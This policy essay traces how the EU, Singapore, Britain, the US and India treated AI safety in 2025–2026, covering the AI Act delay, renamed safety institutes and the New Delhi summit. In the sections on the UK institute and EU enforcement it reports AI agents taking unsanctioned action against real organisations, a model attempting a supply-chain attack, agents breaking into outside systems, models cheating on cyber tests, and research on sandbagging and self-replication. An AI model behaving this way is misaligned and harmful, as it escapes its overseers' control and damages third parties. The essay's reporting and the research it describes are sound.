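Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Council of the EU adopted them on 29 June. They came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

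| Rules | Earlier date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
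| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments also loosened some rules permanently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) no longer requires companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support this understanding. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk, and extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. They also removed industrial machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act and left the Commission to add equivalent requirements under the machinery rules.

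Competitiveness was part of the official case. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council presidency, called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", and the Council traced the whole simplification programme to reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. But the delay was also due to late technical standards. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write the standards that companies would use to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026).

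Late standards would probably have forced some delay regardless of politics, but they don't explain the weaker training duty or the concessions for larger firms, which lawmakers justified by the burden on business. The competitiveness argument therefore seems to explain the permanent changes better than it explains the postponement. Some people who share Draghi's complaint were unimpressed by both the changes and the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

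Lawmakers did not change the duties on general-purpose models, but they gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, wider authority over products built on a company's own models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control among the severe risks that developers must address.

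This is nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in November 2023, when they proposed regulating the uses of AI and leaving the models to voluntary codes. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules burden banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, while the severe-risk duties fall on a few developers, most of them American. By then, most of those developers had also signed the Commission's code of practice and been subject to the duties for a year, so a late campaign to remove the duties would have had fewer allies than in 2023.

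Enforcement is the weaker part. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. Still, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

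On balance, the EU's position in safety talks grew stronger even as it spoke more about competitiveness. It had signed a Paris text with almost nothing on severe harm, but it is now the only secondary AI power that can impose heavy fines on a frontier developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 officials in Brussels were considering a global agreement on AI. A government that already has binding rules has a commercial reason to want such an agreement, because its own companies would lose less if other countries adopted similar rules.

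### Singapore: an industry strategy and a safety consensus

Singapore pursued growth as openly as any of the others. Its second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, and the next budget set aside more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, talent and industry. In 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took charge of a new national AI council, which has missions in manufacturing, finance, health care and transport links. Singapore has no general AI law and relies mostly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

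Singapore also did more than almost any other government to keep scientists talking about severe risks after the Paris summit. In April 2025, alongside a large machine-learning conference, it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions. In May they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them once they are in use, for example through monitoring and the ability to shut them down. The later areas are meant to provide protection if the earlier ones fail.

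The participants also tried to answer the objection that rivals won't cooperate. They identified "areas of mutual interest", where companies and countries gain from sharing safety research even while they compete, much as aircraft makers benefit when the whole industry avoids crashes. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are a plausible example, because a country loses little by helping a rival detect dangers in the rival's own models. Research on making models more reliable is harder to share, because more reliable models are also better products.

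Scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus, no government signed it, and it sets research priorities without promising money for them. It committed Singapore to less than a law would have. But Singapore got American and Chinese scientists to agree on what needed studying, without softening its industrial policy, in the same spring that Solomon was preparing to tell Canadians that international constraints did not work.

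Singapore's position in safety talks grew stronger, partly because of its economic interests. Much of its economy depends on being a trusted place for American, Chinese and other firms to do business, and a reputation for careful technical work adds to that trust. Singapore was already running practical tests with other countries, including a joint exercise with Japan on whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Unlike most of the larger secondary AI powers, it has no company competing to build frontier models, so stricter expectations for frontier developers would burden its own industry very little.

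## 2025 and 2026: new names and remits for the safety institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own institute in June, and the Network dropped "safety" from its name in December. Some critics took the new names as a sign that governments were losing interest in the dangers of AI. Budgets, staff and published tests are a better guide, and they point to quite different conclusions about Britain and the United States.

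### Britain's new name

In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers justified the change by arguing that the institute would increase public confidence in AI, which would lead more firms to use it and so benefit the economy. Kyle said the change was a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". Ministers announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release and promised to seek similar deals with other leading AI companies. This is one of the clearest cases of a secondary AI power using competitiveness to justify a change to its safety institute.

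The institute's remit changed less than its justification. Chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks remained at the top of its list of risks, as they had been at Bletchley. It would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and it gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

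The mention of freedom of speech is odd because the institute tested models and had no power over what anyone published. US Vice President JD Vance had accused European regulators of encouraging censorship three days earlier, and ministers may have had him in mind.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That can't be quite right, since he had just added a team and ruled out a subject. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer pointed out that Rishi Sunak had also asked it to study social harms, such as AI manipulating public opinion or reinforcing biases in transport and emergency services, and that it had invited grant applications on these subjects. Meyer also thought that the renamed institute no longer seemed concerned with AI getting out of control.

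Kyle dealt with both points in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain must not ignore this. He said other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

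In the press release, ministers talked to the public about growth and crime. They mentioned loss of control ten days later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. This suggests that they thought loss of control would do little to win public support, though not that they had stopped worrying about it.

### The British institute's work since 2025

The institute's work changed after February 2025 mostly by growing in volume. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical researchers. By December 2025 it had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). In mid-2026 it had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Since the American body had about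 $15 million that year, the British budget was probably a little under $90 million.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. That is more than the £100 million Sunak gave the taskforce from which it grew. In the same package, Healey gave £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers give largely economic reasons. They argue that Britain will gain from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats, and that managing these risks gives investors the confidence to build there. Sunak had made much the same case in 2023.

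The AI Security Institute's published work suggests that some of this money went to severe risks, as its blog lists many studies on loss of control. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. Later that year its researchers compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They also examined several of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that was not yet public, for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. In April 2026 they published an update on testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

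In February 2026 the institute also announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project had £27 million, including money from its partners. None of this work has an obvious commercial use for Britain, which has few frontier developers of its own.

The institute's research on society also continued after the renaming. Its researchers studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how conversational AI persuades people (published in *Science*), and whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants for research on wider social risks, under a programme it had opened before the renaming. Bias has largely disappeared from its work, but it may never have been a big part of it, since no title or summary on the institute's blog from before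 February 2025 mentions it.

One project does look like industrial policy, a pilot study the institute ran in early 2026 with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity. The study is small next to the institute's cyber and biological work, and there is little sign that the institute's scientists have moved to certifying products for exporters.

The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and the testers did not plant a way in.

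The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the cyber test in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The conditions favoured the models, because the testers had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, this is the kind of measurement that ministers in Seoul had asked for in 2024.

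Two days earlier the institute had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Its scientists believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it. The letter is evidence that the institute had not become a trade promoter.

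The institute still has weaknesses that its name and funding do not affect. It cannot compel the companies it tests to cooperate, so it depends on staying on good terms with them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. It has also had trouble containing its own tests. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published a study of why one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on), and a report on the security changes the institute had made and the work that remained.

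### The American centre

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that governments had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the new centre's duties. It would:

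- develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems
- make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for national-security risks
- assess American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- look for vulnerabilities and malign influence in adversaries' systems, such as hidden back doors
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies
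- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and ensure American dominance of AI standards

The testing duty covers cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, so the work on misuse continued. But Lutnick limited it to "demonstrable" risks and did not mention loss of control. The last duty matters most for safety diplomacy, because it gave the US representative in the Network the job of arguing against other countries' rules. Britain's announcement included no comparable duty.

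Carvao (2025), writing the next day, thought the administration had kept its commitment to standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive. He said the core mission would continue under a new name, with support from both parties (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

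Carson was roughly right about the testing. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre. Officials had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match Lutnick's directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the new agreements as evidence that the administration was becoming more concerned about safety.

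The centre's political position was much weaker than its science. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation. On 2 June President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA the job of developing classified tests of models' cyber abilities, though the centre had been running its own cyber tests for months. Days later, the press reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings.

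Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected, using the argument about winning the race to support more public testing. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that publishing helps American researchers and companies, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown businesses which models to avoid. He asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible.

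The centre published at least two assessments after the reported order, both of Chinese models. One covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The other, a joint evaluation with the British institute, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that in 2026 the centre could publish more easily when its results showed the United States ahead.

The centre's budget is also small for the duties Lutnick gave it. The $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, a Washington think tank, judged this too little for the centre's mandate. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte thought it needed close to $100 million a year. A House Science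 Committee draft bill (2026) would write the centre's duties into law, but its agreements with developers would stay voluntary.

The centre has since changed its name again, and this second change seems to be in name only. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that Trump and several technology executives adopted the term "superintelligence" partly to escape the bad reputation of "AI". By November the federal government was using the term generally, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

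### The Network without "safety"

Members of the Network met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and agreed to the new name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became coordinator.

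In 2024 the members described their purpose as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI. A year later, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they committed themselves to the science of measurement and evaluation. The announcement does not mention risk, but it does argue that public trust in AI leads to adoption, jobs and opportunities for businesses, an argument the founders had not made. British officials wrote the text, though, so this economic argument may reflect the UK's views more than those of Kenya or Japan.

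No government appears to have said publicly who proposed the new name. The British announcement cites the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, which are too general to explain the choice. The United States is an obvious candidate, since it had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier and told the new centre to pursue dominance in standards. "Measurement" is also NIST's speciality. Britain is a candidate too, since it dropped the word first and then became coordinator.

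Pressure from the other members seems less likely, since Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all had institutes with "safety" in their names. Australia had announced its institute only weeks before the San Diego meeting and could easily have left the word out. My best guess is that the United States preferred the change and Britain was happy to accommodate it, but the evidence is circumstantial.

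The members have since published mainly on testing methods. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside organisations that evaluate AI systems, and covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable and keep proper records. It also covers elicitation, or giving a model the prompts and tools it needs to perform at its best. Elicitation matters for severe risks because doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look harmless, and it matters just as much to a company that wants to know whether a product works.

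Three institutes wrote companion papers that show the same mixture. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete AI system, rather than the model alone, in realistic conditions, which is useful mostly to people buying or selling products. Canada's argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold details that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. France's advises testers with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

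The members have done less together on dangerous capabilities. The last joint test on the British institute's list was in July 2025, before the renaming. It examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud and cyber attacks. Pairs of countries have since taken on some of this work. In 2026 Britain agreed to share research with Australia's institute. It also issued a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", so British officials were still willing to use the word "safety" in a statement with one other country.

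### The other institutes

The institutes outside Britain and the United States have mostly kept their names:

| Body | Founded | Remit | Budget | Legal powers | Change since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI; model evaluations | C$50 million over five years | None | C$50 million in the June 2026 strategy to expand research and evaluations |
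| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Evaluation methods, guidance and coordination between ministries | Within a larger state agency | None | Cabinet called for a stronger institute in December 2025 |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research and testing on advanced AI risks | Within a state research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | The act, in force since January 2026, gives it a basis in law |
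| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Testing methods and research, based at a university | S$50 million, awarded in 2022 to the centre that became the institute | None | More work on testing complete systems |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Links existing state bodies that evaluate AI and study its security | Spread across its member bodies | None of its own | None to its name |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Research through universities and other partners, including on bias and deepfakes | Part of the national IndiaAI Mission | None | Still outside the Network in July 2026 |
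| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, for a start in early 2026 | Testing, monitoring and advice to regulators | A$29.9 million | None | Agreements with the British and Canadian institutes |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Within the European Commission | Can demand access to models, order changes, impose fines and have models withdrawn | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

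Competitiveness rhetoric does not predict which institutes changed their names. Japan wanted to be the world's most AI-friendly country and South Korea wanted to rank third in AI, yet both created bodies with "safety" in the title, and neither appears to have dropped the word. In Canada, Evan Solomon complained of "over-indexing on warnings" in 2025, but a year later his government set aside more money for the institute under its original name.

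Of the eight bodies, only the EU AI Office, which never had "safety" in its name, can compel a company to do anything. For a developer deciding whether to cooperate, that power matters far more than an institute's name, although the Office's evaluation unit is small for the job.

### Criticism of the security label

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was concerned about the British institute's new defence partners. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the weaknesses of frontier models used in national security, such as cyber vulnerabilities and the leaking of sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could give these models official approval before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

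The published record does not support her fear of superficial checks. For example, the institute has reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations and released a method for breaking through the best-defended systems. Her point about independence is stronger, because since the renaming the institute has deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind and formed new ones with Microsoft and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Much of any work for the Ministry of Defence would probably be secret, so outsiders would struggle to judge its quality.

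Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that ministers seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. He also said a narrower remit could leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. Kyle's letter only partly addresses this. The programmes he named fund ways of reducing bias and help organisations adopt AI responsibly, but neither sounds like a replacement for government scientists testing the most capable models. Birtwistle's objection probably describes the clearest loss from the British renaming.

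Defenders of the new names can reply that talking about security protected the funding. Ministers of any party find it easy to pay for defence against hackers and terrorists, whereas "safety" had come to suggest regulation and, to some American conservatives, censorship. The British evidence fits this argument, since a Conservative government created the institute and two Labour prime ministers have kept and enlarged it. But models also became much better at hacking over the same period, which might have led the Treasury to spend more under any name. Canada also found new money for an institute that still has "safety" in its title, and Australia founded one.

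The American case is harder for the defenders to explain. Lutnick's centre used the language of security and innovation from its first day and still had to borrow part of its budget. Once the White House came to see advanced models as a serious national-security problem, it gave the classified testing to the National Security Agency and others, which had a better claim to that work than a small office in a standards agency.

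## February 2026: the New Delhi AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, about ten weeks after the Network dropped "safety" from its name. It was by far the largest of the four, and its declaration was the first without the word "safety". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul and six in Paris.

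### Why India chose "impact"

The Indian government had an ambitious industrial policy for AI. Through the IndiaAI Mission, it offered subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). It aimed to provide 100,000 by the end of 2026. India generated nearly 20% of the world's data but had only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity.

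On 5 November 2025 India's electronics and IT ministry published national guidelines on AI governance. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and the drafting committee wrote that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. It also listed global competitiveness among the goals. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025), S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, stressed that the government had chosen to avoid prescriptive regulation.

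But the same committee made safety part of its seventh principle. It listed loss of control over AI systems as a risk, recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors, and asked for a national incident reporting system and proper resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Indian officials were therefore willing to write about safety in a domestic document that put growth first, so domestic industrial policy does not by itself explain why the word "safety" disappeared from the summit declaration.

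The organisers' public arguments were mainly about access to AI. Their background note, published by IndiaAI, describes a widening "Global AI Divide" in which a few countries and companies hold most of the resources, so the systems they build suit their own languages and circumstances. In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Krishnan had said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to achieve real growth.

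The organisers applied the same reasoning to safety. They worried that only rich countries would have the tools to test models before release, audit algorithms and detect bias, and they wanted to share those tools instead of relying on rules that "may stifle innovation". This is a serious argument, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust someone else's results. But even with good tools, a government in Nairobi or Dhaka can do little about a dangerous model that a company is still developing in California.

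Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission and was a lead organiser of the summit, was blunter in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). One of his three goals was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". He insisted that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but said that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is a weak reason to move on, since the Bletchley signatories were mostly worried about models that did not exist yet. The week before the interview appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

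Singh's export ambition is a competitiveness argument, and it fits with the argument about access because Indian firms hope to sell AI services to poorer countries if those countries adopt AI widely. It is hard to say which argument mattered more to the Indian government, but the access argument probably did more to win over the other signatories. Lucia Velasco, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Transformer that a leading AI power has little reason to discuss the national-security side of AI with countries far behind it. Most developing countries were more worried about getting the technology at all.

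### Seven pillars

The signatories organised the declaration under seven headings, each with at least one voluntary initiative:

| Pillar | Aim | Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to the means of building and using AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including through open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
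| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures and technical solutions | Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Wider access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | AI skills and literacy | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
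| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

In most cases the signatories only "take note of" the initiative, which commits them to nothing. Some initiatives had narrower support than the declaration. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter itself. Others may prove useful. The Impact Commons describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms, and the money, skills and partners it needed. African courts with a similar common-law tradition are now trying the system.

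The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for maximising benefits, and praised "industry-led voluntary measures". They came closest to addressing severe risk when they said that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They did not mention biological or cyber attacks, loss of human control, the safety institutes or the second *International AI Safety Report*, published earlier that month. In Seoul less than two years earlier, many of the same governments had described how a model might deceive its overseers.

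The name of the safety theme seems to have changed during the preparations. The organisers called it "Safe and Trusted AI" in their background note, but in the revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, the heading was "Secure and Trusted AI" and the text below it already matched the final version. Governments have not said who asked for the change. Britain and the United States had both taken "safety" out of their institutes' names, so "secure" suited them and either may have asked for it. The Indian organisers may also have made the change themselves because they expected an objection.

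The working group on this theme, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired, had also planned a "global governance framework for AI", according to Transformer. The declaration contains no such framework, though the "voluntary guidance note" attached to the Trusted AI Commons may be what remained of it.

The signatories did not mention competitiveness, investment or a race in the official text. As in Paris, the competitiveness rhetoric appeared mostly in the surrounding announcements.

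### Who signed

On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsers: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some reports therefore gave 86 and others 88. Four more countries joined later, Colombia apparently last, so the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 90 countries and the two organisations. Singh and colleagues write of 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

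About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so more than two dozen did not endorse the text. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had signed at Bletchley but not in Paris, signed again in New Delhi, but Türkiye did not. China signed, although it was "all but absent" from the event, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, as Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME.

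### Why the United States signed

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The day before the endorsement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the American delegation, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He called the summits' move from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic, and complained that UN discussions kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

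Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes Washington's signature mainly to the soft commitments, and suggests that it may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. This explanation is only partial, because the Paris statement was also voluntary and the United States did not sign it.

The bigger difference is in the vocabulary. American officials had reportedly disliked the Paris text's emphasis on multilateral institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi declaration contains no reference to the UN and none of the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "sustainable". Its environmental language is mostly about energy efficiency, which data-centre operators already want, and it includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. Since neither text contained much on severe risk, cutting the remaining safety language probably mattered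 less to Washington than these other changes.

The United States also wanted India's cooperation. On the Friday of the summit, the two governments signed a joint declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, after a period of friction over its purchases of Russian oil. These agreements would have made it awkward for the United States to refuse India's summit declaration the next day.

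Kratsios also used the summit's focus on adoption to promote American AI exports. He told the other delegations that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic, and offered them "real AI sovereignty" using American technology: "They build it; it's yours." He announced financing for developing countries that import American systems, volunteers to help deploy them, and a programme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.

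Britain signed as well. In Paris it had objected that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. Both objections apply at least as strongly to the New Delhi text, which has less on governance and only a few vague phrases on security. Britain's signature is much easier to explain if it had mainly been staying close to Washington, although it also had its own reasons not to offend India.

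### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Canada's Cohere, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

The companies voluntarily promised to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Companies remain free to choose their tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Abhishek Singh had pushed for the usage data because he thought governments could use it to plan training. Anthropic already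 published such data.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described the New Delhi promises as safety commitments. That description is generous but partly justified, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Tamil or Swahili. The promises were far easier to keep than those made in Seoul, where companies had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below a threshold. Nobody renounced the Seoul commitments, but Perrigo noted that the companies did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

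Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed risks, including loss of control, "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Company leaders also raised the dangers on stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI to match human abilities in general within five years. Both companies had just signed commitments about usage data and languages.

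### More than $200 billion

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that he also claimed more than $250 billion of infrastructure commitments. The largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates:

- Reliance Industries, with its telecom arm Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years.
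- Adani promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power.

These two pledges total $210 billion, but the companies plan to spend the money over seven years or more. If Vaishnaw's figure for the next two years depends on them, it is much too high.

American firms mostly announced smaller or older plans. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to Singh and colleagues. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, building on the $17.5 billion it had pledged to India the previous year. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' new data-centre business.

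The biggest pledges in New Delhi were domestic, whereas foreign investors had supplied most of the money in Paris. Domestic investment would leave India with more control over the data centre buildings, though not over the chips inside them. The government had already offered a long-term tax holiday to cloud providers that use Indian infrastructure. Singh and colleagues warn that most Indian data centres are in cities already short of water, and that a company can build one without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. They estimate that the industry's water use will more than double between 2025 and 2030, to 358 billion litres. India had just endorsed the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, but its domestic rules did not require anyone to meet them.

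### Middle powers after Davos

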